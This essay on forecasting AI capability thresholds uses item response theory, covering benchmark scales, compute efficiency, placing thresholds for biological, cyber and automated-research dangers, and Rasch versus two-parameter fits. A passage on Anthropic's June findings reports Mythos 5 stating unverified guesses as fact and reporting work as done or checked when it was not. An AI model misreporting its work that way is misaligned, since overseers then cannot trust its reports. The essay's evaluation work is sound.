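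The benchmarks mostly measure how well a model exploits known flaws. No unsaturated benchmark measured how well models find new flaws in source code, so the seven-month lead may not apply to finding them. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of these vulnerabilities with the same spending. In curl, a heavily audited software library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

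### Is the gap between American and Chinese models widening?

CAISI finds that the gap between the best American and Chinese models is widening, while the testing company Artificial Analysis finds that it is steady.

Part of the disagreement could come from the unit used to measure the gap, because a constant lag in months becomes a larger gap in ability when growth speeds up. If Chinese models are always eight months behind, the gap is 0.23 units when the American frontier rises by 0.352 units a year, and 0.46 units after growth speeds up to 0.689 units a year.

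The choice of benchmarks probably matters more. It did for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose delay was much shorter on its developer's benchmarks than on CAISI's. If Chinese developers increasingly train for well-known public benchmarks, an index based on those could show a steady gap while tests that include private tasks show a growing one. The gap could also be growing in long agentic tasks but not in mathematics, and then the overall trend would depend on how much weight each subject gets.

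CAISI's comparisons of individual models do not show a growing delay. The delay was eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and six months for GLM-5.2 a few months later. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the gap in ability could still be widening. To settle the question, an analyst would have to test the same models on both sets of benchmarks and report the gap in both ability and months.

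### How ability grows with training compute

A trend over time combines several causes. Developers spend more computing power on training each year, and they also learn to use it better. Ho and colleagues separated the two with the formula

C = k log F + b,

where F is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and log is the natural logarithm. Here b does not stand for item difficulty. It measures the quality of a model's algorithms and data: a model with a higher b reaches the same ability with less compute.

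Compute and algorithms have improved together, so a regression across all models could not separate their effects. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k within families of models that one developer had trained the same way at different sizes. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units of ability, which is about eight months of progress at the frontier.

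With k fixed, they calculated b for the other models and measured how fast it rose among frontier models, leaving out models distilled from others. The rate was 0.297 units a year. Each year, developers could therefore reach a given ability with less compute by a factor of

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

If compute had stayed constant, better algorithms alone would have raised ability by about 0.3 units a year. Total growth was 0.55 units a year, which leaves about 0.25 for compute. That corresponds to 4.5 times as much training compute each year (e^(0.25/0.168)), assuming both rates apply to the same models. If compute grew by a factor of only about 2.1 a year, the square root of 4.5, ability would rise by 0.42 units a year instead of 0.55. Algorithmic progress might also slow, because researchers need compute to test their ideas.

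The sixfold estimate is very uncertain because k appears in an exponent. The table shows the results for each Llama family's k, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Family used for k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly efficiency gain, most able models | Yearly efficiency gain, models with the highest b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12–0.48) | 5× (2–10) | 8× (6–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05–0.47) | 4× (1–10) | 4× (3–6) |
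| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24–0.49) | 20× (7–50) | 30× (20–40) |

A lower k raises the estimate in two ways. Compute then explains less of the growth in ability, so b has to rise faster, and each unit of b also corresponds to more compute. Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result, which is far above earlier estimates, but had no strong reason to exclude it. Across all three families, the estimates range from no improvement to a 50-fold gain each year.

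The estimate also depends on the choice of frontier. The last column follows the models with the highest b at each time, which are not necessarily the most able, because a small model can be very efficient. On this frontier, the central estimate is a ninefold gain per year, with a range of 3-fold to 40-fold.

The formula also assumes that k is the same for every model. If a new algorithm helps large models more than small ones, it raises k and not just b, so the yearly gain depends on the amount of compute. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this assumption. Reasoning models gain ability by spending more compute on each answer. F does not include that compute, so the formula counts the gain as an improvement in algorithms.

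### Item response scaling laws

A more controlled experiment supports the logarithmic relation, at least for small models. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used 6,612 checkpoints, or versions of models saved during training, from models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters trained on 25 different data mixtures. All the checkpoints had answered the same 37,682 questions from ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Estimated ability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

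Scaling laws let a developer predict how a large model will perform before paying to train it. The traditional method first predicts the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, from compute, and then converts the loss into a benchmark score:

loss ≈ αF^(−β) + γ, score ≈ Aσ(B(loss − L₀)) + S.

This takes seven parameters, which the developer has to estimate again for each data mixture and benchmark. In the item response version, the developer estimates the difficulty and slope of each question once, then fits only a straight line for ability for each data mixture. The predicted score is the average chance of success over the questions.

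Truong and colleagues calibrated the questions on five of the data mixtures. For each model trained on the other 20, they estimated ability from 50 questions per benchmark, out of an average of almost 3,800. They used the probability that the model gave to the correct option instead of scoring answers as right or wrong. They fitted the lines to smaller models, extended them to 1 billion parameters, and checked how many pairs of data mixtures the predictions ranked correctly.

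The method did about as well as the best traditional one on ARC Challenge, ARC Easy and MMLU, and better on four other benchmarks, including CommonsenseQA and PIQA. It found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag or WinoGrande. Truong and colleagues explain that nearly all the questions on these three have similar difficulties and slopes, so they give little information about models elsewhere on the scale. The standard deviation of the difficulties was 0.19 on BoolQ and 0.55 on ARC Challenge.

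The ability estimates also predicted scores on harder questions. Truong and colleagues split each benchmark into an easy and a hard half, estimated ability from the easy half alone, and predicted scores on the hard half. They also used ability estimated on ARC Easy to predict scores on ARC Challenge. The predicted curves were close to the real ones. This is encouraging for capability scales, which rely on the same kind of transfer. However, the difficulties of the hard questions were already known from other models, and a forecaster has no such estimates for a benchmark that no model can solve yet.

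In a smaller experiment, Truong and colleagues applied the method to repeated attempts. If a model has a probability P of solving a question in one attempt, its chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − P)^n. If P is 2%, the model has a 36% chance of failing all of its first 50 attempts. An analyst who relied on the observed rate would then predict that it never will succeed, although it would almost certainly do so within 1,000 attempts. An item response fit avoids this error because it estimates P from the model's ability and the question's difficulty. The experiment covered 12 models and 120 questions, with up to 2,500 attempts per question. Using only 50 attempts per question, the fit predicted the results of many attempts better than the observed rates did for nearly all combinations of model and benchmark.

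The pretraining experiment also gives a reason to doubt the sixfold efficiency estimate. Truong and colleagues gave each data mixture its own slope and starting level, so k can depend on the training recipe. Ho and colleagues took k from three Llama families and applied it to every developer's models. If better data make compute more productive, part of the growth that Ho and colleagues attribute to b comes from a rising k. The experiment used models with at most 1 billion parameters, so it cannot establish how large this effect is at the frontier.

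## How can a dangerous capability threshold be placed on the scale?

To forecast a date from a growth rate, an analyst needs a level for the trend to reach. Safety policies do not supply one, because they define dangerous capabilities in words. For example, an AI model crosses Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it can functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. To place this threshold on an ability scale, an analyst has to decide which results would show that a model can replace those experts.

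### Relevant tasks and a success rate

The most direct approach is to collect tasks that an attacker would have to complete, estimate their difficulty, and choose a success rate p that counts as dangerous. Solving the two-parameter formula for ability then gives the threshold, θ = b + logit(p)/a.

The right success rate depends on the consequences of failure for the attacker. If an attack has five independent stages of equal difficulty and a single failure ends it, an AI model needs a 96% chance on each stage to have an 80% chance of completing the attack. Under the Rasch model, this puts the threshold 3.1 logits above the difficulty of the stages. If the attack instead has only one stage and the attacker can try it a hundred times unnoticed, a 0.7% chance per attempt gives an even chance of at least one success, so the threshold is 5.0 logits below the stage's difficulty. The two thresholds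 are about 1,400 points apart on CAISI's scale, three times the gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

A fixed cut-off can also separate models that hardly differ. In April 2026, Anthropic counted a score above 80% on two long virology tasks as a notable capability. On one of them, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 81%. Anthropic treats such scores as one indicator among several, so a score above 80% does not by itself mean that a model has crossed the policy threshold.

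### Panels of experts

Exam boards have long had to turn phrases such as "competent to practise" into a pass mark. In a method the psychometrician William Angoff described in 1971, judges imagine a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimate that candidate's chance of answering each item correctly. The pass mark is the sum of these chances.

A panel on AI risk could do the same for a barely dangerous model. Suppose three tasks have difficulties of 1, 2 and 3, and the panel estimates that such a model would have an 80%, 60% and 40% chance of completing them, respectively. The expected number of successes is 1.8, which corresponds to an ability of 2.47. Under item response theory, each estimate also implies an ability by itself, so the panel can check whether its estimates are consistent. Here the three abilities are 2.4, 2.4 and 2.6, so the estimates are consistent. If the panel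 had said 80% for all three tasks, the abilities would be 2.4, 3.4 and 4.4, and the panel would need to reconsider how much the tasks differ in difficulty.

In the bookmark method, which testing companies developed in the 1990s, judges get a booklet of items ordered from easiest to hardest. Each judge places a bookmark at the last item that the borderline candidate would have mastered. "Mastered" usually means a two-thirds chance of success, so under the Rasch model the cut is 0.69 logits above the difficulty of the bookmarked item. A 50% criterion would put the cut at the item's difficulty, and an 80% criterion would put it 1.39 logits above it. On CAISI's scale, going from 50% to 80% raises the threshold by 241 points.

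Judges who are told to use 80% should place their bookmarks on easier items, which would leave the cut where it was, but judges of human exams tend to adjust too little. The cut therefore depends partly on the organisers' arbitrary choice of criterion. Under the two-parameter model, the criterion can also change the order of items in the booklet. An item with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 0.5 comes before one with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 2 if the criterion is 50%, but after it at 80%.

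The harder problem is that nobody has seen an AI model that is only just able to help cause a catastrophe, whereas teachers have met many borderline students. Judges of AI risk would have to imagine both the model and the people using it. The thresholds they set would probably vary widely, and a forecaster should include that variation in the uncertainty around the predicted date.

### The level of a known model

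An analyst can use a real model as the borderline case instead of imagining one. In April, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking skills, although the company's safety policy did not require this. A government could decide that any model at least as capable should also be kept from general release.

Anthropic has used reference models in the opposite direction, to show that other models are safe. It judged that Mythos Preview was below its threshold for automated AI research, so it treated Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which were less capable overall, as below the threshold too. This inference works only if the weaker model has no unusual strength in the skill the threshold covers.

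The threshold should refer to the model rather than its published score, because the score changes whenever the index is refitted. The uncertainty in the score also matters, since in June the 95% interval for Mythos Preview was almost seven points wide, or about half a year of progress at the rate before its release.

### Levels of human expertise

Policies often compare AI models with people, so placing people on the scale would help. Researchers at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab took human scores from published studies and entered groups of people in Epoch's 2025 fit as if they were AI models. The average human got an ability of 0.55, a skilled generalist 1.54, a domain expert 2.54, a committee of experts 2.97, and a top performer 4.53. GPT-5 is at 2.81, between the domain expert and the committee.

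Most of the groups have only two to four scores. Both scores listed for top performers are 90%, one by a leading player on GeoBench and the other by a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist on MATH. The skilled generalists scored 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, which is worse than guessing, partly because the benchmark's creators chose questions that non-experts got wrong.

The order of the groups also depends on which benchmarks are included. The lab left out eight of the 38 because they test things like common sense, which have been easy for people and hard for AI models. With those eight included, the average human ranked above the domain expert.

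The lab forecasts that AI models will reach the top-performer level by October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. Reaching it by October 2027 would take growth of about 0.8 units a year from GPT-5. At the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues estimated, it would take until September 2028. The lab warns that matching experts on closed test questions does not mean a model can replace them at work, which is what a threshold like CB-2 is about.

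### Conversion to task length

Task length is easier to connect with a real project than an ability value is. Ho and colleagues related the two by fitting a line to about 60% of the models for which METR had measured a time horizon, and they checked it on the rest. The result was

task length = exp(3.69C − 4.58), or C = (ln(task length) + 4.58)/3.69.

The unit is not stated, but it is apparently minutes. If so, the formula gives GPT-5 about three hours, while METR's own estimate was a little over two.

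Suppose a policymaker decides that an AI model is dangerous once it can complete, half the time, attacks that would take an expert a month. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, so the threshold is

C = (9.21 + 4.58)/3.69 ≈ 3.74.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an ability of 2.65. At 0.55 units a year, the remaining 1.09 units to the threshold take 2.0 years, which gives August 2027. The 95% interval for the growth rate runs from 0.45 to 0.67 units a year. The slower rate gives 2.4 years, or January 2028, and the faster rate gives 1.6 years, or March 2027.

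This range covers error in the growth rate but not in the formula, and Ho and colleagues call such interpretations of the scale "fairly speculative". Each doubling of the required task length delays the date by about four months. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% could add most of a year, because AI models reach 80% only on much shorter tasks. Units can cause an error of similar size. Ho and colleagues convert their forecast for October 2028 into a task length of 17 weeks, which roughly fits the formula only if a week has 168 hours. An analyst who likewise counted a month as 720 hours, instead of counting only working hours, would get a date almost nine months later.

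Measurements since then suggest a slightly earlier date. The formula and the trend predict a time horizon of about eight hours for early 2026, but METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, argues that task lengths are now growing tenfold a year, compared with 7.6-fold under the formula. At that pace, starting from three hours for GPT-5, AI models would reach 167 hours around May 2027. Direct measurements may not confirm that a model has crossed the threshold, however, because METR could not set an upper limit for Claude Mythos 5 even with its hardest tasks.

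The essay's author also guesses that models able to do six-month tasks would roughly double the speed of research inside AI companies. The table compares that threshold with the others, assuming growth of 0.55 units a year from GPT-5. The human levels come from the policy lab's refit, so their distances are measured from 2.81.

| Threshold | Level | Units above GPT-5 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of experts | 2.97 | 0.16 | November 2025 |
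| One-month task | 3.74 | 1.09 | August 2027 |
| Six-month task | 4.22 | 1.57 | June 2028 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 1.72 | September 2028 |

All four thresholds could plausibly stand for "as good as the best experts", but their dates span almost three years. The choice of threshold matters more here than the uncertainty about the growth rate.

### General or domain-specific scales

A general index is based on much more data than an index for one danger. Most dangerous projects also require a mix of skills, such as planning, coding and recovering from errors, and AI models that are better at one kind of task are usually better at others. A general trend can therefore give a warning even when nobody has built a good test for the danger itself.

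However, an attacker may need only one unusual strength from an AI system, and a general index averages that strength with everything else. A program built only to design proteins might have a very low general ability, or no score at all, and still be useful for making a weapon. A general index can also give little weight to the skills that matter. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on mathematics at the top of its scale. He would watch Anthropic's index for signs that AI is speeding up AI research, because coding agents matter more for that.

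In cybersecurity, general and cyber-specific scales have so far given similar warnings. Mythos Preview's lead over the trend was only about two months longer on Epoch's cyber index than on Anthropic's general one, and GLM-5.2's delay was two months shorter in cybersecurity than overall. Both differences are well within the error. Two cases are too few to show that this will continue, and they provide no evidence about biology.

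Before a threshold is placed on a domain scale, someone should check what its benchmarks test and how they are scored. Epoch AI's cyber index has about fifteen benchmarks, and only one concentrates on defence. ExploitBench keeps the usual security protections switched on, while ExploitGym switches them off. Several benchmarks count a single attempt, but OpenAI's simulated network attacks count a success if any of 16 attempts works. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts would score 10% under the first rule and 81% under the second. The fit can allow for this by giving the benchmark a lower difficulty, but a threshold based on that benchmark would still refer to success within 16 attempts.

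It therefore makes sense to use a general scale to estimate when a dangerous capability might arrive, and domain tests to decide whether it has. The domain tests should start well before the general trend reaches the threshold, because a model may be stronger in the domain than its general ability suggests.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Under Anthropic's policy in early 2026, AI models could cross this threshold by dramatically accelerating AI progress or by becoming able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Acceleration is a change in the slope of the trend, so it does not correspond to any ability level.

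Anthropic introduced its index in April to rule out such an acceleration. It reasoned that if overall capabilities are not improving faster, AI cannot be making them improve faster. But the bend at Mythos Preview was too steep for Anthropic to rule out a doubling this way, so it relied on other evidence. The most important was that in daily use the model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold.

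METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and judged a similar survey weak evidence, partly because of its size and framing. It also objected that the report had overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. For example, a company might double its pace with models that still need human supervision. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast if staff really worked four times as fast, though its author doubted that they did.

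In June, Anthropic cited the index as evidence against a continuing acceleration. It also described failures from a sample of 886 uses of a nearly finished version of Mythos 5. In 41 uses the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or checked when it was not. These failures are good evidence that the model could not replace the staff, but weaker evidence about the pace of progress, which the index scores could not settle either.

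Anthropic revised its policy in July. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the new version compares the pace of progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects twice that rate and the increase is plausibly due to automation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers this change and a revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

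The public version of that report put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including results for unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The public index scores up to September had given little sign of a sustained doubling in pace. But METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and was only 1.4 times when it included other developers' models. Outsiders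 cannot easily check which analysis is best because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Experts disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed it by mid-July, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low. Cotra thinks the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, the company decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not trigger it, and Mowshowitz objected.

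Because the estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, the outcome depends on the burden of proof. Anthropic can wait if it must act only when a doubling is clear, but it should have acted already if it must act unless it can rule a doubling out. A policy can settle this in advance by specifying the index, the baseline period, the models to include, and how probable a doubling has to be. The episode also tests the guess about six-month tasks. If METR is right, the doubling came more than a year before the date in the table, with models that had much shorter time horizons.

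### What the scale leaves out

An ability estimate describes what an AI model can do in a test, but the danger also depends on who can use the model and for what. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on one model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Without the safeguards, both products would have the same ability.

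Safeguards can have a large effect. The earlier Fable 5 passed hacking requests it detected to the weaker Opus 4.8. On CyScenarioBench, which tests complete simulated attacks, Opus 4.8 succeeds 16.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for Mythos 5. Capability thresholds should therefore use results without safeguards, and a risk assessment should account for safeguards separately, including the chance that someone gets around them.

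The date on which a threshold is crossed also depends on who has access to the model. Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was about eight months behind the leading American models. If that delay persists, a capability that a company first restricts to vetted partners will be freely available, without reliable safeguards, less than a year later.

Success in a test may not carry over to a real attack. Mythos Preview completed a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. Anthropic concluded that the model could attack small company networks with weak security, such as those without active defences. A well-defended network is a harder item, and its owner can respond during the attack.

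The gap is wider in biology, because nobody can safely run the full test. In a June exercise, pairs of people spent two days working with Mythos 5 on a plant pathology problem. Graders estimated that the results represented 40 to 95 days of work, and teams of general biologists did better overall than teams with specialists in the field. Anthropic still judged the model to be below CB-2. The model had produced few new ideas and often failed to question flawed plans, and Anthropic could not test its designs in a laboratory.

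In a similar exercise with Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but scored no report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that this was below the threshold, but asked what number would have crossed it. An expert panel could set that number before the next model is tested.

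## Does the choice between the Rasch and two-parameter models change the predicted date?

The choice can move the predicted date by many months. If a threshold requires a success rate p on a task with difficulty b and slope a, the ability needed is b + logit(p)/a, which depends on the slope unless p is 50%. For success rates above 50%, the Rasch model's common slope puts the threshold too low for tasks with shallower slopes than average and too high for tasks with steeper ones.

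### The case for equal slopes

Under the Rasch model, total scores contain all the information about ability, and a comparison between two AI models does not depend on which items they took. Forecasters need the second property because AI models from different years have few items in common. Stanford AIMS Lab describes two schools of thought. The prescriptive school says these properties define good measurement, so analysts should look for items that fit the Rasch model. The descriptive school says analysts should choose a formula that fits the data, and that discarding sound items to make the slopes equal loses information about which items separate AI models best.

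A small set of AI models also gives few results for estimating each slope, which is a practical argument for the Rasch model. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, which tested 24 AI models, warns that slope estimates are especially fragile at this size and uses priors to stabilize them. CAISI cites predictive performance as one reason for using the Rasch model but gives no figures.

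*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) used the answers of 172 test takers to 217,268 questions from 22 datasets. It hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them from the rest. The two- and three-parameter models predicted the hidden answers no better than the Rasch model, probably because there were too few test takers. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) found no consistent gain from extra parameters. With its own neural-network method, the two-parameter version predicted answers worse than the one-parameter version, but the four-parameter version did best.

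Dhar and colleagues found that a model that fits better can be worse for selecting benchmark items. In their translated benchmarks, the two-parameter model generally fitted the answers within each language better than the Rasch model did. They then used each model to select the most informative half of the items, and checked how well scores on that half ranked AI models not used in the fit. With the Rasch selection, the median rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.97 on MGSM and 1.00 on MMLU. With the two-parameter selection, it was 0.95 on MGSM and 0.83 on MMLU.

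### The case for separate slopes

The strongest evidence against equal slopes comes from the safety study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. They collected one answer from each AI model to each item, with output randomness set to zero, and scored it by the benchmark's prescribed method, which was a text match, a trained classifier or a language model judge. They dropped items on which every AI model got the same result, which left 5,067, and fitted each of the eight benchmarks separately.

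Some of the roughly tenfold spread in the estimated slopes is noise, since estimates would differ even if the true slopes were equal. The likelihood-ratio test allows for this by comparing the improvement in fit with what chance would produce, and it rejected equal slopes on all eight benchmarks, with p-values below 10^−109.

Even when slopes differ, they can be hard to estimate, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also ran a split-half check. They randomly divided the AI models into two halves, fitted the two-parameter model to each, and picked the 25 items with the steepest slopes in the first half. In the second half, these items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests. An item often ranks among the steepest because chance has inflated its estimated slope. With priors on the item parameters, the figures rose to 68% and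 76%.

A forecaster who bases a threshold on an item because it looks steep will predict too early a date if the item's slope is overestimated. If the true slope is 68% of the estimate, reaching an 80% success rate that was predicted in eight months will take about twelve. If the true slope is 28% of the estimate, it will take more than two years.

The Rasch model's comparisons are independent of the items only if the model fits the data. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* removed each of its nine reference models in turn and re-estimated the item difficulties. If the Rasch model were exactly right, the typical item's difficulty would have shifted by about 0.03 logits. It shifted by 0.08 to 0.12, depending on the category of items. The ranking of the items barely changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.978, but a few items shifted by more than ten logits. Unequal slopes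 or a second ability could cause such shifts.

### Why the statistical criteria disagree

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also report a result that seems to contradict their test. The Rasch model did better on seven of the eight benchmarks under a common criterion called BIC, while the two-parameter model did better on all eight under another, AIC.

AIC and BIC both start from twice the log-likelihood and subtract a penalty for each parameter. If all the true slopes were equal, each extra slope would raise twice the log-likelihood by about 1 by chance. On AdvBench, which has 520 items, the published figures imply a rise of about 3.9 per slope. That is more than AIC's penalty of 2 but less than BIC's, which is about 5.1 here, the logarithm of the number of AI models. AIC therefore favors the two-parameter model, and BIC favors the Rasch model. The slopes on AdvBench do differ, since the rise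 is well above 1, but about 170 results per item are too few to justify the extra slopes under BIC.

The same reasoning applies to *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, in which the Rasch model had the better BIC on 21 of 25 benchmarks. That study had only 12 AI models. Its result is a good reason not to estimate slopes from 12 models, but weak evidence that the slopes are equal.

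An analyst can compromise between one slope for all items and a free slope for each, as the current ECI does with a shared prior on the slopes. Epoch AI starts from a spread of about 0.5 on the log scale, which would put about two-thirds of benchmark slopes within a factor of 1.65 of the typical one. If the data showed no differences in slope, the estimated spread would shrink and the fit would approach the Rasch model. A shared prior works better for 41 whole benchmarks than for thousands of single tasks with 30 results each, where it would largely determine each slope.

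### The same threshold with two slopes

WeirdML and ARC-AGI show how much the slope can matter. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. Suppose the best AI model is also at 145.4, so it is expected to score 50% on both, and a forecaster wants to know when the best score on WeirdML will reach 80%.

The logit of 80% is 1.386, so the best model has to gain 1.386/0.08 = 17.3 points. If ability rises by 10 points a year, this takes about 21 months. If both benchmarks instead have their average slope, 0.145, and everything else stays the same, the required gain falls to 1.386/0.145 = 9.6 points, which takes just under 12 months.

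For ARC-AGI the error is in the opposite direction. With ARC-AGI's own slope, the best model needs 6.6 points, or about eight months, so the common slope makes the forecast almost four months too late. The table gives the timing for other success rates, in months before (−) or after (+) the best model reaches 145.4.

| Expected score | WeirdML, slope 0.08 | ARC-AGI, slope 0.21 | Either, slope 0.145 |
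|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −21 | −8 | −11.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | +21 | +8 | +11.5 |
| 95% | +44 | +17 | +24 |

The two models predict the same date for a score of 50%, but their predictions differ more as the score approaches 0% or 100%. If a benchmark's slope is shallower than the common slope the Rasch model assumes, AI models reach low scores earlier than the Rasch model predicts and near-perfect scores later. A safety team that wants a warning when AI models first succeed at a fifth of some dangerous tasks could therefore get it nine months late by assuming a common slope. The same assumption would lead a team concerned only with reliable success to expect the danger too soon.

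A different growth rate changes these waits by the same factor. At 13 points a year, roughly the historical rate, the two predicted dates for reaching 80% on WeirdML are 16 and 9 months away. The first wait is still 1.8 times as long as the second, because 0.145/0.08 is 1.8.

### What a full refit does to the abilities

The example changed the slopes and kept the abilities fixed. In a real Rasch fit, the abilities would change too, because the two formulas weight the items differently.

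Suppose that WeirdML and ARC-AGI are single tasks. In the two-parameter model, ARC-AGI's slope is 2.6 times WeirdML's, so a success on it counts 2.6 times as much. A task's information is proportional to the square of its slope. ARC-AGI provides 87% of the combined information about an AI model at 145.4, but only 42% about one at 165.4, because the stronger model almost always succeeds on it. In a Rasch fit that gives both tasks the same difficulty, each provides half the information at every ability level.

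The next table shows the result of fitting the Rasch model to scores that exactly match the two-parameter model's predictions for five AI models spaced 10 points apart. By symmetry, the two benchmarks again get equal difficulties, so each AI model's Rasch ability is the logit of its average score.

| Two-parameter ability | WeirdML | ARC-AGI | Average | Rasch ability (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
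| 125.4 | 17% | 1% | 9% | −2.30 |
| 135.4 | 31% | 11% | 21% | −1.33 |
| 145.4 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 155.4 | 69% | 89% | 79% | 1.33 |
| 165.4 | 83% | 99% | 91% | 2.30 |

The Rasch fit stretches the middle of the scale relative to both ends, because the steep benchmark separates AI models well there. If one of these AI models came out each year, the yearly gains would be 0.97, 1.33, 1.33 and 0.97 logits. Steady progress would seem to speed up by more than a third and then slow down again.

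The refit also changes the predicted date. On the Rasch scale, 80% on either benchmark corresponds to 1.39 logits, which an AI model reaches when its average score is 80%. This happens at 155.9, 12.6 months after 145.4. At 155.9, the model's actual score is about 70% on WeirdML and 90% on ARC-AGI. In this case, the change in the abilities moves the WeirdML forecast about a month later, but it is still eight months too early.

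Real scales use many more items, and a mixture of steep and shallow ones at every level of difficulty would reduce the stretching. On SWE-bench Verified, Bulut's Rasch and two-parameter abilities had a correlation of 0.995. That still leaves a typical disagreement of about 10% of the standard deviation of the abilities, or between two and three months if one standard deviation equals two years of progress. The two models can also agree closely about abilities but disagree about a threshold, because the threshold depends directly on the slope of the item that defines it.

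### The shape of the curve

Both models also assume the same S-shaped curve. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line instead, and it did about as well (R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the S-curve) in a tenfold cross-validation, which predicts each tenth of the scores from the other nine. AIC and BIC favoured the S-curve. Both versions had a separate slope for each benchmark, so this comparison did not test the Rasch model.

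Two curves that predict existing scores equally well can give very different dates for scores near the top. For example, suppose a straight line meets the WeirdML curve at 20% and 80%. At 10 points a year, both take 21 months to go from 50% to 80%. Going from 80% to 95% takes another 23 months on the WeirdML curve but only 10 on the line. Using the straight line brings the 95% date forward by 13 months, while using the common slope of 0.145 brings it forward by 20. In this example, the shape of the curve affects the date more than the choice of slope does only above about 98%.

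Stanford AIMS Lab describes a way to test whether the Rasch model fits poorly because its curve has the wrong shape or because items have different slopes. The test applies when AI models have attempted each item many times. The analyst still assumes that success depends only on ability minus difficulty, but fits the curve's shape to the data, requiring only that the curve never falls. If this fits as well as the two-parameter model, one curve is enough for all items and only the logistic shape was wrong. If items still need their own slopes, the scale loses the Rasch model's equal intervals.

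### Comparisons of actual forecasts

No published study appears to compare the dates that Rasch and two-parameter fits give for the same AI results and threshold. The closest evidence concerns METR's time horizons. METR fits a separate curve of success against task length for each AI model, then draws a line through the resulting horizons over time.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an online analysis, fitted four Bayesian item response models to the same results, each with a different assumption about how ability changes over time. The models predicted left-out results almost equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts were very different. The choice of trend can therefore change the forecast even when the item response data can't show which trend is right, and a forecaster who compares only the Rasch and two-parameter models may understate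 the uncertainty.

According to the same analysis, METR's horizons for 80% success are wrong by a factor of about ten. At the growth rate in Ho and colleagues' formula, task lengths take about 14 months to grow tenfold, so a correction of that size would move the predicted date for 80% success by more than a year. As with WeirdML, the problem arises at success rates away from 50%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lists the assumed relation between task length and success among the most important sources of uncertainty. It also lists task selection, which often adds uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction, or about four months at the same growth rate.

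### How to choose

A forecaster can use results from later AI models to choose between the Rasch and two-parameter models. Before seeing either predicted date, the forecaster writes down the threshold as a success rate on named tasks. The forecaster then picks a cut-off date, such as a year ago, and fits both models to the results available at that time, with priors on the slopes in the two-parameter fit. The item parameters stay fixed from then on.

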